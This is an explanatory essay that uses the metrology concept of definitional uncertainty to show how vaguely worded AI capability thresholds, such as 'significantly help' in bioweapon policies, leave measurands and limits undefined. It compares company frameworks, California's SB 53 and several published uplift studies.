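# Definitional uncertainty in vaguely specified AI capability thresholds

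## What is definitional uncertainty?

Several AI companies publish policies that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, sets a threshold for AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. It is not obvious what to measure to find out whether a model has reached that threshold. Help could mean that more people finish the work, or that they finish it sooner. The comparison could be with people who have a search engine, or with people who have last year's AI model. The work could be the whole path from ordering materials to using the weapon, or one harmless laboratory task that stands in for it. Each choice yields a different quantity,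 and the wording of the threshold fits many of them. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold.

In metrology, the science of measurement, definitional uncertainty is the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in the definition of the quantity being measured. Better testing does not reduce it. A larger or more careful experiment gives a more precise figure for whichever quantity the experimenters chose, but it does not settle whether a vaguely worded threshold refers to that quantity.

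### The basic terms

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer or a law calls for stronger safeguards. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy linking such thresholds to safeguards. Anthropic's framework, for example, links its weapons threshold to filters that block dangerous exchanges, controls on which trusted users may bypass the filters, and security measures for the model itself. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, these frameworks served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

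Weapons thresholds usually concern uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with a stated baseline, such as the internet alone.

The remaining terms come from metrology, whose standard dictionary is the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). The measurand is the quantity that someone intends to measure, which may differ from the quantity the instrument measures. The dictionary's *measurand* entry gives the example of a steel rod in a room at 23 °C, when the measurand is the rod's length at 20 °C. The rod is slightly longer at the higher temperature, so the reading needs correcting.

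Measurement uncertainty is the spread of values that one can reasonably attribute to the measurand, given the evidence. Metrologists often express it as a standard deviation, called the standard uncertainty. JCGM's *measurement uncertainty* entry counts definitional uncertainty as one component of the total, alongside others such as imperfect corrections. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) record that two working groups could not agree on a new definition of measurement uncertainty, so the draft of the next edition keeps the old one.

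A limit is the value we compare a measured quantity with, and crossing it changes the verdict. A decision rule, fixed in advance, turns a measured value and its uncertainty into a verdict such as "crossed" or "not crossed". On a road with a limit of 50 km/h, for example, the police might fine only drivers whose measured speed exceeds 53 km/h, to allow for camera error. The allowance of 3 km/h is part of the decision rule, not the limit.

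### The entry in the vocabulary

Entry 2.27 of the vocabulary defines definitional uncertainty as the component of measurement uncertainty that results from "the finite amount of detail in the definition of a measurand". Most of the entry's practical meaning is in two of JCGM's notes to it.

The first note describes definitional uncertainty as the practical minimum uncertainty that any measurement of a given measurand can achieve. This much uncertainty remains even if a laboratory eliminates every other source. The second note adds that any change in the descriptive detail leads to another definitional uncertainty, so the minimum depends on how the measurand is defined. For an AI threshold, whoever writes the policy sets that minimum. The team that runs the tests can lower it only by writing policy themselves, because they would have to add detail that the policy left out.

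A third note gives the older name, "intrinsic uncertainty", which appears in the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (JCGM, 2008), the handbook that laboratories follow to work out how uncertain their results are. A complete description of a measurand would take an infinite amount of information, according to the *Guide*, so every real definition leaves some room for interpretation. This matters when the room is large compared with the accuracy required.

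The Guide's example is the thickness of a sheet of material at a specified temperature. A technician brings the sheet to roughly that temperature, measures it at one place with a micrometer, and corrects the reading for the micrometer's calibration, the small difference in temperature and the slight compression of the sheet by the instrument. The corrected figure is a good value of "the thickness of the sheet". If the technician had measured somewhere else, the figure would have been different but equally good, because the definition doesn't specify a place. JCGM recommends estimating the resulting uncertainty by measuring at several places, and states that a smaller uncertainty requires a fuller definition. The definition also omits less obvious conditions, including humidity, barometric pressure and how the sheet is supported.

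Adding detail to a definition reduces definitional uncertainty but never entirely removes it. The Guide also gives a far more careful definition of the speed of sound in dry air, which specifies the temperature, the pressure and the proportions of four gases to several decimal places. Even this assumes infinite plane waves of vanishingly small amplitude, which no laboratory can produce. The definition of a measurand needs enough detail to make the remaining uncertainty negligible for the measurement's purpose, and JCGM concedes that this may not always be practicable.

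People disagree about whether such a measurand has one true value that nobody can determine or a set of true values, though under JCGM's *true quantity value* entry, people may call the value "essentially unique" when definitional uncertainty is negligible. The concept seems likely to remain in use, since ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), a draft of the fourth edition that went out for a vote in April 2026, keeps it under the longer name "definitional measurement uncertainty".

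### A shaft that is not quite round

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the floor works. A workshop turns a steel shaft with a nominal diameter of 20 mm. The shaft is slightly out of round, so its diameter varies with the direction of measurement, from 19.996 mm to 20.004 mm. The range is 0.008 mm, or 8 µm. The instrument has a standard uncertainty of 1 µm. The drawing specifies "the diameter" without giving a direction.

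Every value in the range satisfies the drawing, so suppose that each of them deserves the same weight. The values then follow a uniform distribution that extends *a* = 4 µm to either side of the middle. The variance of such a distribution is the average of *x*² between −*a* and +*a*, which comes to *a*²/3. Its square root is the standard uncertainty due to the definition:

*u*(definition) = *a*/√3 = 4/√3 ≈ 2.3 µm

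The instrument contributes another 1 µm. When contributions are independent of each other their variances add, so the combined standard uncertainty is the root of the sum of the squares:

*u*(combined) = √(*u*(instrument)² + *u*(definition)²) = √(1² + 2.3²) ≈ 2.5 µm

If the workshop buys an instrument that is ten times better, with a standard uncertainty of 0.1 µm, the combined uncertainty falls by only 0.2 µm, to √(0.1² + 2.3²) ≈ 2.3 µm. A perfect instrument would reduce it by practically nothing more. Adding one word to the drawing, so that it specifies the "mean diameter", removes the 2.3 µm term and leaves an uncertainty of 1 µm with the old instrument.

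Weighting all diameters equally was an assumption, and it affects the answer. If the shaft is a smooth oval and all directions are weighted equally instead, more of the weight falls near the extreme diameters, and the definitional term becomes 4/√2, or 2.8 µm. The drawing gives no reason to prefer either weighting. There is a floor on the uncertainty in both cases, but its exact size depends on a judgement about how to distribute probability over what the definition left open.

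The new word in the drawing also requires more measurements, because the workshop must measure in many directions to find the mean diameter. A single measurement in a random direction would still have an uncertainty of 2.3 µm, but this would now be ordinary sampling error, which shrinks with more measurements and falls to about 0.5 µm with 25 random directions. Under the old drawing, measuring in 25 directions would have shown very well how the diameter varies, but would not have reduced the uncertainty in "the diameter" at all.

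Definitional uncertainty can change a verdict. Suppose the drawing sets an upper limit of 20.003 mm, and the workshop accepts a shaft only if the measured value plus twice its standard uncertainty does not exceed that limit. If "diameter" means the mean diameter, the measured value is 20.000 mm with an uncertainty of 1 µm, so the sum is 20.002 mm and the workshop accepts the shaft. If it means the largest diameter, the measured value is 20.004 mm and the workshop rejects the same shaft. If the drawing doesn't specify which is meant, the workshop can report the middle value, 20.000 mm, with the combined uncertainty of 2.5 µm. The sum is then 20.005 mm, so the workshop rejects the shaft, and it would do so even with a perfect instrument.

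### Choosing among definitions

In *On the Measurand Definition* (2006), the measurement scientist Luca Mari considers how to define the diameter of a cylinder's bore. Some engineering standards define it as the largest diameter that fits inside the bore. Mari asks why one should not use the average distance between opposite points instead, or even the difference between the largest and smallest distances. The cylinder itself doesn't rule out any of these definitions, but the purpose of the measurement gives a reason to choose one. If a piston has to pass through the cylinder, it makes sense to compare the cylinder's smallest internal distance with the piston's largest external distance, because this predicts whether the piston will go through, and a trial can test the prediction.

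An admissible reading of a vague threshold is a precise version that fits both its wording and its purpose. For AI thresholds too, the purpose rules out some readings but seldom leaves only one. A threshold about helping novices make weapons does not admit a reading that requires the model to help professors, or one that counts any time saved, however little. It may well admit a reading that compares the model with the internet and another that compares it with older AI models. Anthropic's policy names a baseline, the best AI models of 2023, in its threshold about novel weapons, but not in its threshold for people with basic training.

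Mari also considers the objection that a quantity just is whatever a particular operation measures. On this view, a bore that gives different readings in different directions has several diameters, and no definition is incomplete. The view has some appeal for capability thresholds, since it suggests replacing the vague phrase with an operational definition that names the test, the conditions and the score that count. Mari replies that hardly anybody holds the view in its radical form. People give properties meanings that stay stable across situations, and any single operation captures only part of such a meaning. "Diameter" has an ordinary geometrical sense, and a definition can be incomplete relative to that sense. The same is true of "help". A policy may stipulate that a certain score on a certain test counts as significant help, but readers will still ask whether people with that model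 could in fact build a weapon, since that was the reason for having a threshold.

A more precise definition also takes more work to apply. Metal rods lengthen as they warm up, and Mari describes two ways to handle this. One can leave temperature out of the definition and accept a larger intrinsic uncertainty, or define the measurand as "length at 20 °C". The second option should give a smaller uncertainty, but someone must then measure the temperature and correct for any departure from 20 °C. Temperature is then a measurand too, and its definition may also need more detail.

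### The width of a line on a chip

The shaft is a textbook case, but working metrologists have not entirely settled such problems in semiconductor manufacturing. Manufacturers need to know the width of the tiny lines that make up a circuit, and an industry roadmap sets a target uncertainty of ±0.17 nm for isolated lines by 2028 (a nanometre, nm, is a millionth of a millimetre). *Titanic overconfidence*, by Dixson, Pintar and colleagues (2026) at NIST, the United States' national measurement institute, explains why that target is hard to reach.

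The width of a line with a perfectly rectangular cross-section is the distance between its left and right edges. Real lines are often closer to trapezoids, wider at the bottom than at the top, so the definition has to name a height or some kind of average. Different methods also measure different quantities under the name "width". A microscope images a small region, while a scattering method directs light or X-rays at a larger area and infers a width from the resulting pattern, assuming that the lines do not vary systematically across the area. Dixson and colleagues conclude that a measurand defined in too little detail "admits a range of correct values". In an early comparison of a scanning probe with an optical scattering method on trapezoidal lines, the two methods gave inconsistent results for the width at the bottom, one of three widths compared.

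They then reanalyse a comparison of three methods on lines about 13 nm wide. Transmission electron microscopy had given 12.9 ± 0.3 nm, scanning electron microscopy 13.4 ± 0.2 nm and X-ray scattering 12.6 ± 0.3 nm, each with 95% coverage. The ranges from scanning electron microscopy and X-ray scattering do not overlap. Using a statistical model that allows for disagreement between methods, they estimate 0.5 nm of extra spread that none of the individual uncertainty estimates covers. This extra spread is usually called dark uncertainty.

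Errors of definition may account for part of the 0.5 nm, but the figure should not be read as a measurement of definitional uncertainty. The comparison, which concerned the width at the middle of the line, removed some other components of uncertainty, such as doubt about the scale of the instruments, so that causes of this kind could be detected. Other potential causes of dark uncertainty include faulty physical models and differences between tools, laboratories and people. A comparison can measure the total without assigning it to any of them. The Guide warns that a vague measurand can lead laboratories to disagree, but disagreement alone does not prove that the definition is at fault.

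In the study, the relative weight of the dark uncertainty also rose as linewidth methods improved and their stated uncertainties fell, which is consistent with the shaft calculation. A loose definition has no noticeable effect while instruments are crude, but it starts to matter once the rest of the measurement is precise.

### Sampling error, bias and construct validity

Mari's *Measurability* reproduces the Guide's list of ten possible sources of uncertainty in a measurement. The first is an incomplete definition of the measurand. Most of the others concern how the measurement is carried out: samples that do not represent the measurand, coarse instruments, inexact reference standards, and readings that vary under apparently identical conditions. People who discuss AI evaluations often call all these problems "uncertainty", but they are worth separating because they call for different remedies.

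Sampling error comes from observing a limited number of cases. In an uplift experiment, again with invented numbers, 100 people attempt a laboratory task with the internet alone and 100 others attempt it with an AI model as well. In the first group 10% succeed, and in the second 20%. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.05, or 5 points. The standard error falls to 2.5 points with 400 people in each group, and to half a point with 10,000. The experimenters would then know the difference almost exactly for this task, these people and this baseline, but they would be no more certain that the threshold's author had these in mind.

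Instrument bias is an error that repetition does not average away, such as that of a micrometer that always reads 3 µm too high. In the uplift experiment, the graders are part of the instrument, and they might be more lenient towards work from the group with the AI model. Experimenters can correct bias by calibrating the instrument against something whose value is already known, and Mari points out that they can recognise a systematic error only if such a reference value exists. When the definition is vague, several answers are right, so there is no single reference value and nobody can calibrate the graders until somebody decides what counts as success.

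Construct validity, a term from psychology and education, is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A multiple-choice virology exam, for example, may be a poor guide to whether a model can help a beginner in the laboratory. Of the three problems, this one is closest to definitional uncertainty, because in both cases the reported number may not be the one the reader wanted. But calling a test invalid assumes that the ability is defined clearly enough to tell that the test misses it. If a threshold specifies hands-on laboratory work in detail and the evaluators set a written exam, the definition is precise but the test is invalid. When the definition is vague, two tests can each be valid for a different admissible reading of the threshold and still give different results on whether the model has crossed it.

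The drawing of the shaft left the measurand open but gave the limit as a number. A vague threshold often leaves both open. For example, "significantly help" does not define the measurand ("help") or the limit ("significantly"). Strictly, the vocabulary's entry covers only an undefined measurand. An undefined limit has much the same practical consequences, since no experiment can reveal how many percentage points of uplift the threshold's author would have called significant.

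In practice these problems occur together, and it is rarely obvious which one is causing a disagreement about a model's abilities. One way to tell is to imagine that the evaluators had run, without error, every experiment that either side could ask for. If the two sides would then agree on whether the model had crossed the threshold, their disagreement was about evidence, and more or better testing would resolve it. If they could accept every result and still disagree, the problem is the wording of the threshold.

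## What do the published capability thresholds leave undefined?

Anthropic's threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons (kinds that already exist) is a single sentence with no footnotes. Anthropic left it unchanged in version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026. Designing an experiment to test whether a model meets the threshold requires at least eight decisions that the wording leaves open.

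### The non-novel threshold, phrase by phrase

The threshold describes the people receiving help as "individuals or groups" with basic technical backgrounds, and its only example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree. A microbiology graduate who has grown bacteria for three years fits this description, and so does a software engineer who has never held a pipette. Clear explanations of laboratory technique might help the engineer a great deal but hardly help the microbiologist. A group of six also fits, and its members can divide the work and catch each other's mistakes.

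The sentence gives no baseline, though Anthropic's earlier wording did. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, reproduces the wording in force in May 2025. That wording compared full access to the model with the online resources available in 2023, and assumed that attackers had funding, up to a year and no specialised expertise at the start. These details are absent from version 3.0, Anthropic's full rewrite of the policy in February 2026, and from version 3.4. Anthropic's testers may still use the old assumptions, but the published threshold no longer requires them to.

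The published thresholds omit how much time and money the attackers have, so a tester has to choose those too. Saving a beginner six months of reading can determine whether an attack is feasible in three months, but it matters much less if the beginner has three years.

The task is to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon. A strict reading requires the model to help with every step through deployment, while a looser one requires help only with the hardest step, since the user might manage the rest. Testers have to use stand-ins because nobody can legally run the whole process as an experiment, and the wording doesn't specify which steps matter or how many. The phrase "chemical and/or biological" adds to the difficulty because synthesising a nerve agent and growing a pathogen require different skills, though the "or" suggests that help with either is enough.

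Anthropic's policy requires the weapons to have "serious potential for catastrophic damages", but specifies no number of deaths or probability. A footnote elsewhere in the policy gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples of "catastrophic risk". If "catastrophic damages" has the same meaning, a weapon that could kill ten thousand people might not qualify. A lower bar would better suit a threshold about people with undergraduate degrees and familiar weapons, but the policy does not clearly set one.

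A tester must also decide whether the model's safeguards are on or off. The threshold exists to determine whether a model needs strong filters, so testing it with the filters on would be circular. Good filters would prevent any help, which would keep the model below the threshold and make the filters seem unnecessary. The safeguards are therefore off in every admissible reading, but the readings still differ on whether the model gets web search, laboratory software or extra training in biology.

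The last two decisions concern the words "significantly help". Testers have to choose a measure of help, such as the success rate or the time taken, and the choice can alter the result of an uplift trial. They must also decide how much help is "significant". Presumably the word means "large enough to matter", but Anthropic gives no figure for that. It cannot mean statistically significant, or unlikely to arise by chance alone, because a large enough trial makes even a trivial difference significant in that sense. The policy assigns judgement calls about its interpretation to an employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer.

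Anthropic's table of thresholds also uses "significantly" in the safeguards it recommends for this threshold. Once a model has crossed it, the company recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. Both the threshold for stronger safeguards and the standard those safeguards have to meet therefore depend on an undefined amount.

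### Undefined measurands and undefined limits

These gaps are either in the measurand or in the limit. A gap is in the measurand if filling it differently, with everything else unchanged, changes the measured figure, and in the limit if doing so can change only the verdict. The users, the baseline, the task, the outcome, the time and money, the state of the safeguards and the measure of help all belong to the measurand. Only the size of a "significant" effect belongs to the limit.

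A cut-off that helps to describe the event being assessed is part of the measurand, not a limit on it. "Catastrophic" is such a cut-off, because it marks a level of harm. For example, experts might estimate the chance that a team of novices could make a weapon able to kill 1,000 people, and then the chance that it could make one able to kill 100,000. These are two quantities with different values, and each needs its own limit before anyone can reach a verdict. "Basic" in "basic technical backgrounds" is also part of the measurand.

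In metrology, "definitional uncertainty" strictly covers only gaps in the definition of the measurand, the quantity being measured, so applying it to the word "significantly" in a threshold extends the term. The extension is fairly natural, since better testing removes neither kind of vagueness. But a vague limit makes the comparison between the measured value and the limit doubtful, without changing the value or its uncertainty.

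The two kinds of gap also differ in how much testing they require. When only the limit is open, testers can publish a single figure and readers can apply their own limits. If a well-specified trial finds an uplift of 10 percentage points, a reader who sets the limit at 5 points and one who sets it at 20 will disagree about whether the uplift is significant, but both can use the result. When the measurand is open, a reader who had a different baseline in mind needs another experiment. If each of the seven gaps in the measurand could be filled in just two acceptable ways, and these could be combined freely, the sentence could describe 2⁷ = 128 different quantities, of which a developer could realistically measure only a few.

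### How other developers word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" and a more demanding "Critical" level for biological and chemical capabilities. Its text dates from April 2025 but still seems to be in use. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way by August, but OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released that November, still has sections on High and Critical biological capabilities. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is in its second version, from April 2026. For Google DeepMind, the table below gives the wording from version 2.0 of the company's framework, which the Frontier Model Forum quoted in May 2025. Google has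 since revised that framework.

For each company, the table shows the level closest to Anthropic's non-novel threshold: OpenAI's High level, Google DeepMind's threshold for low-resourced actors, and Meta's scenarios for actors of low or moderate skill.

| Gap | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (as of May 2025) | Meta (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | "Novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | A "low-resourced actor"; no skill level | Small cells of low or moderate skill |
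| Baseline | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | None stated | Two different ones, with and without existing AI models |
| Task | Creating known biological or chemical threats | "Dual-use scientific protocols", not named | Complex chemical or biological workflows, not named; or making a low-impact attack worse |
| Outcome | A "known" threat; a footnote puts figures on "severe harm" | A "mass casualty event"; no figure | Known "medium-impact" weapons; no figure |
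| Time and money | None stated in the threshold | "Low-resourced"; no figure | None stated in the scenarios; tests may take costs into account |
| Safeguards during tests | Not in the threshold; tests aim at the full extent of capabilities | None stated in the threshold | Typically off |
| Measure of help | "Counterfactual assistance" that enables creation | Increase in ability to cause the event | Contribution to a threat scenario |
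| How much help | "Meaningful" | "Significantly assist", with a "substantial increase" in ability | "Substantially contribute", defined as being "a material factor" |

OpenAI's wording is the most specific of the three. It gives a year for the baseline, explains what a novice is, and defines severe harm for the whole framework as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. It is less clear whether that definition limits the High threshold, which refers only to "known" threats. Some known poisons could hardly kill more than a few people at a time. Readers could apply the definition of severe harm to the threshold, as its purpose suggests, and exclude such poisons, or they could read "known" literally and include them.

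Meta uses two baselines in one document. To decide which risks belong in the framework, the company asks whether an outcome is possible with existing tools but without general-purpose AI. Its glossary, however, describes uplift studies in which the control group may use textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. If the control group used last year's model, an equally useful new model would show no uplift, even if both helped beginners a great deal compared with no AI. Meta's definition of "substantially contribute" also relies on the word "material", which is about as vague as "substantial".

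Meta's framework is more exact about cyberattacks than about biology. For example, a model stays at the lowest risk level for cyberattacks if it scores below 75% in every category of simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each challenge. Meta gives no score for how capable a model must be to count as high-risk in biology. The figures in the framework's biology pages, such as at least 80% refusals or safe answers on one test, are for judging safeguards.

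The choice of baseline matters more as models improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of novices succeed at some task without AI, and that each new model adds 5 percentage points, so 30% succeed with the fourth. The fourth model's uplift is then 20 points over no AI but only 5 over the third model. If the threshold is an uplift of 10 points, a developer who compares each model with no AI reports a crossing at the second model, while one who compares each model with its predecessor never reports a crossing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this kind of gradual escalation "risk creep".

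Fixed baselines also have drawbacks. OpenAI's comparison with 2021 attributes to the new model a lot of help that people could now get from other models. According to the Forum, a fixed standard may also put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others use weaker safeguards. The Forum doesn't choose between the two approaches, and both seem compatible with the purpose of a threshold. A government that wants to know how dangerous the world has become would want the fixed baseline, while a company deciding whether its own release makes things worse has some reason to prefer the moving one.

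### "Significant", "meaningful" or "material"

In its brief on biological thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum compared the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It found slight variations on one core idea, which is whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. According to the brief, all the thresholds describe the necessary uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". Developers must therefore judge for themselves how much uplift is acceptable and how much calls for further action. The Forum, whose own members wrote the thresholds, concedes that this subjectivity may make it harder to compare safety benchmarks across companies.

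The word "all" is a little too strong. Meta's entry in the brief's appendix contains none of the three words. It describes small cells that acquire "sufficient" scientific and operational capabilities to succeed at complex workflows. Meta's main test at that time was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. That standard is demanding but comparatively clear, because a model doesn't meet it if the attackers had another way to succeed. In April 2026 Meta made "substantially contribute" its primary standard instead. The new test can catch models that the old one would have missed, but its limit is vaguer, so the Forum's observation fits Meta better now than when the Forum made it.

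It is also unclear whether the adverbs and adjectives differ in strength. Amazon's threshold requires "material uplift" and OpenAI's "meaningful" assistance, but the wording doesn't show which company would act first. Microsoft uses several grades. A model reaches its medium level if it gives an expert "some assistance" with a known threat, and its high level if it gives "meaningful uplift" to an expert working on a novel threat or to a moderately skilled person working on a known one. This suggests that "meaningful" is more than "some", but the threat or the person's skill changes along with the adjective, so the scale reveals little about how much help either word means.

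### Numbers for harm in California's SB 53

California has supplied some of the missing figures. SB 53, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could leave more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incidents it covers include a model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The act also sets a partial baseline by excluding risks from information that people can already find in a substantially similar form without a foundation model.

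The act quantifies the harm but not the AI's contribution to it. A developer's model must "materially contribute" to the deaths or damage, and the risk must be "foreseeable and material". The act gives no percentage, probability or success rate for these terms. Suppose a group poisons 60 people after a model corrected two errors in its procedure. The number of victims exceeds the statutory figure, but lawyers could still dispute whether the model contributed materially. In terms of the earlier distinction, the legislature filled a gap in the measurand and left the limit on the AI's contribution undefined. The act also sets no capability threshold of its own. It leaves that to large developers, who must describe how they define and assess theirs.

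Even for harm, SB 53's figures are only one choice among several. The Frontier Model Forum reports that the British government's National Risk Register classifies an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. The Forum found no standard numerical definition across AI developers. An attack that killed 200 people and did little economic damage would exceed SB 53's figure but fall well short of both the British one and OpenAI's. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning instead of adopting a statutory definition, and the company deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under one of the two meanings Anthropic uses but not under the other.

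### The novel-weapons threshold before and after May 2026

Anthropic has written a more detailed threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, a separate entry in its policy that concerns expert teams rather than beginners. The February 2026 version set this threshold at AI systems able to "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make or obtain weapons and deploy them. The weapons had to be capable of far more damage than catastrophes such as COVID-19. This wording had much the same gaps as the non-novel threshold.

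On May 26, 2026, Anthropic replaced the earlier threshold to "better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). The new threshold covers AI systems that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is currently the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic explains that, with the model, a well-resourced team could do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to four footnotes in the current version, the weapons must be able to cause events at least as bad as COVID-19, and the team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading universities. "Otherwise" might mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and the "small number" of specialists might be in the hundreds.

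The revision largely specifies who the users are and what they can spend. It also gives a baseline and defines the task as the whole process from design through testing and formulation to release, though only "as relevant". The outcome is now compared to COVID-19, which is an easier standard to apply than "catastrophic", although COVID-19's harm could be measured by deaths, economic losses or both. Anthropic gives the team's resources, the 2023 models and the number of specialists as examples, so another tester could choose somewhat different values and still comply with the text.

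The largest improvement concerns the limit. "Significantly" specified no amount, whereas "substitute" refers to the contribution of a leading specialist. Testers can ask such specialists to attempt part of the work and compare the results with the model's. But specialists differ in ability, and a team that recruits one may still fail. The threshold gives no success rate, so it is unclear whether a model qualifies if it can replace the specialist in one attempt out of ten, or only if it does so nearly every time. The threshold also doesn't specify the team's deadline or the state of the model's safeguards. Its wording assumes that expertise is the main barrier. If materials or equipment turned out to be the harder problem, a model that solved it would seem to fall outside the threshold, however much it helped.

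The change in definition may also have changed whether Anthropic's models meet the threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, according to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company's models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. Such uplift is close to what the February wording described. The models would not necessarily have crossed the old threshold, though, because it also required damage far beyond COVID-19, while the new one requires only damage on the same scale. The revision made the threshold harder to reach in one respect and easier in another, and the net effect for a given model depends on which condition it comes closest to failing.

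## Does the verdict of an uplift experiment depend on how uplift is defined?

The verdict of the largest laboratory trial so far depends on how uplift is defined. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 novices worked on a series of biology tasks, about half of them with AI models and the rest with only the internet. The group with AI models completed the main sequence of tasks slightly less often, but it got further through almost all the intermediate steps and took about six days less, on average, over one of the tasks. A reader would therefore conclude that the models gave no uplift if uplift means finishing the work, but some if it means faster or further progress.

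### How the main studies filled the gaps

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe that trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to work with the internet alone. The other 77 also had access to the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Both groups received safety training but no other instruction in laboratory work.

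The five tasks used harmless materials to imitate the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completion of the three central tasks. Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed them, compared with five people without (6.6%). The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of values compatible with the data) from −9.9 to +6.9.

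A study of computer-based work from the same month seems to point the other way. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices problems from eight test collections, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI models. The other 47, who could program, typically did one task each, either with the models or without them. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

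People with AI models scored higher on seven of the eight collections. On the eighth, the two groups scored about the same, 53% with AI models and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave everyone the key scientific paper for the task. If so, the paper strengthened the baseline and left less for the models to add.

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026) set out to fill the gaps in a threshold before running their experiment. They asked non-experts to write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They used a search engine as the baseline and required every scenario to aim for at least 100 casualties. For the biological scenarios, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not hold a degree in the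 subject. Someone with a biology degree would fit Anthropic's example of a basic technical background but could not have joined this group.

Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if it was both statistically significant and large enough to be meaningful, and confirmed it only for radiological weapons. If the criterion is instead whether the instructions were as good as an expert teacher's, plans written with AI help sometimes met it in other categories too. The verdict also depends on which weapons a threshold covers. A company whose threshold covers radiological weapons would find confirmed uplift in these data, while one whose threshold covers only chemical and biological weapons, as Anthropic's does, would not.

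They also distinguish between helping people write a plan from scratch and helping them improve an existing one. To measure improvement, they compared the plans people wrote on a first day without the model with the same people's plans from a second day with it. No group spent the second day revising without the model, so part of any improvement could come from the extra day.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial with a different baseline. Novices planned a biological task with either a pre-launch version of the Beam model or Kimi K3, an existing AI model. The result was not statistically significant. Even a much larger trial of this design could not show how much Beam helps compared with the internet, because the control group had an AI model.

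Earlier planning studies had similar trouble with the threshold. In January 2024, OpenAI compared people who had GPT-4 with people who had only the internet, and found it hard to say what increase in scores would be meaningful. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported an uplift ratio of 2.53 from a planning trial. Zhang and colleagues report that such trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to that model, but they call the samples in earlier uplift studies extremely small, with 8 to 10 participants, for example.

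The three larger studies filled the gaps in these ways:

| Gap | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 153 people with almost no laboratory experience | 57 biology novices, most of them able to program | Non-experts, with a minimum and maximum level of training for most weapon types |
| Baseline | The internet without AI | The internet without AI | A search engine |
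| Task | Hands-on work with harmless materials | Questions and programming on a computer | A written attack plan |
| Time | 39 sessions of four hours | Up to 13 hours for the longest task | One or two planning days |
| Safeguards | Safety classifiers off | On, but about 90% of users gave no sign of difficulty with them | Model tested before release |
| Measure of help | Share of people who completed three tasks | Accuracy | Experts' scores for accuracy, completeness and chance of success |
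| How much help | No limit; a test for any increase | No limit; an estimate of the increase | "Material": statistically significant and of meaningful size |

### Percentage points, ratios and odds

Uplift can be reported on different scales, such as a ratio or a difference in percentage points, and these can give quite different impressions. A ratio of 2.53, for example, could mean that success rose from 10% to 25% (15 points) or from 30% to 76% (46 points). A threshold that only requires "significant" help does not specify which scale to use.

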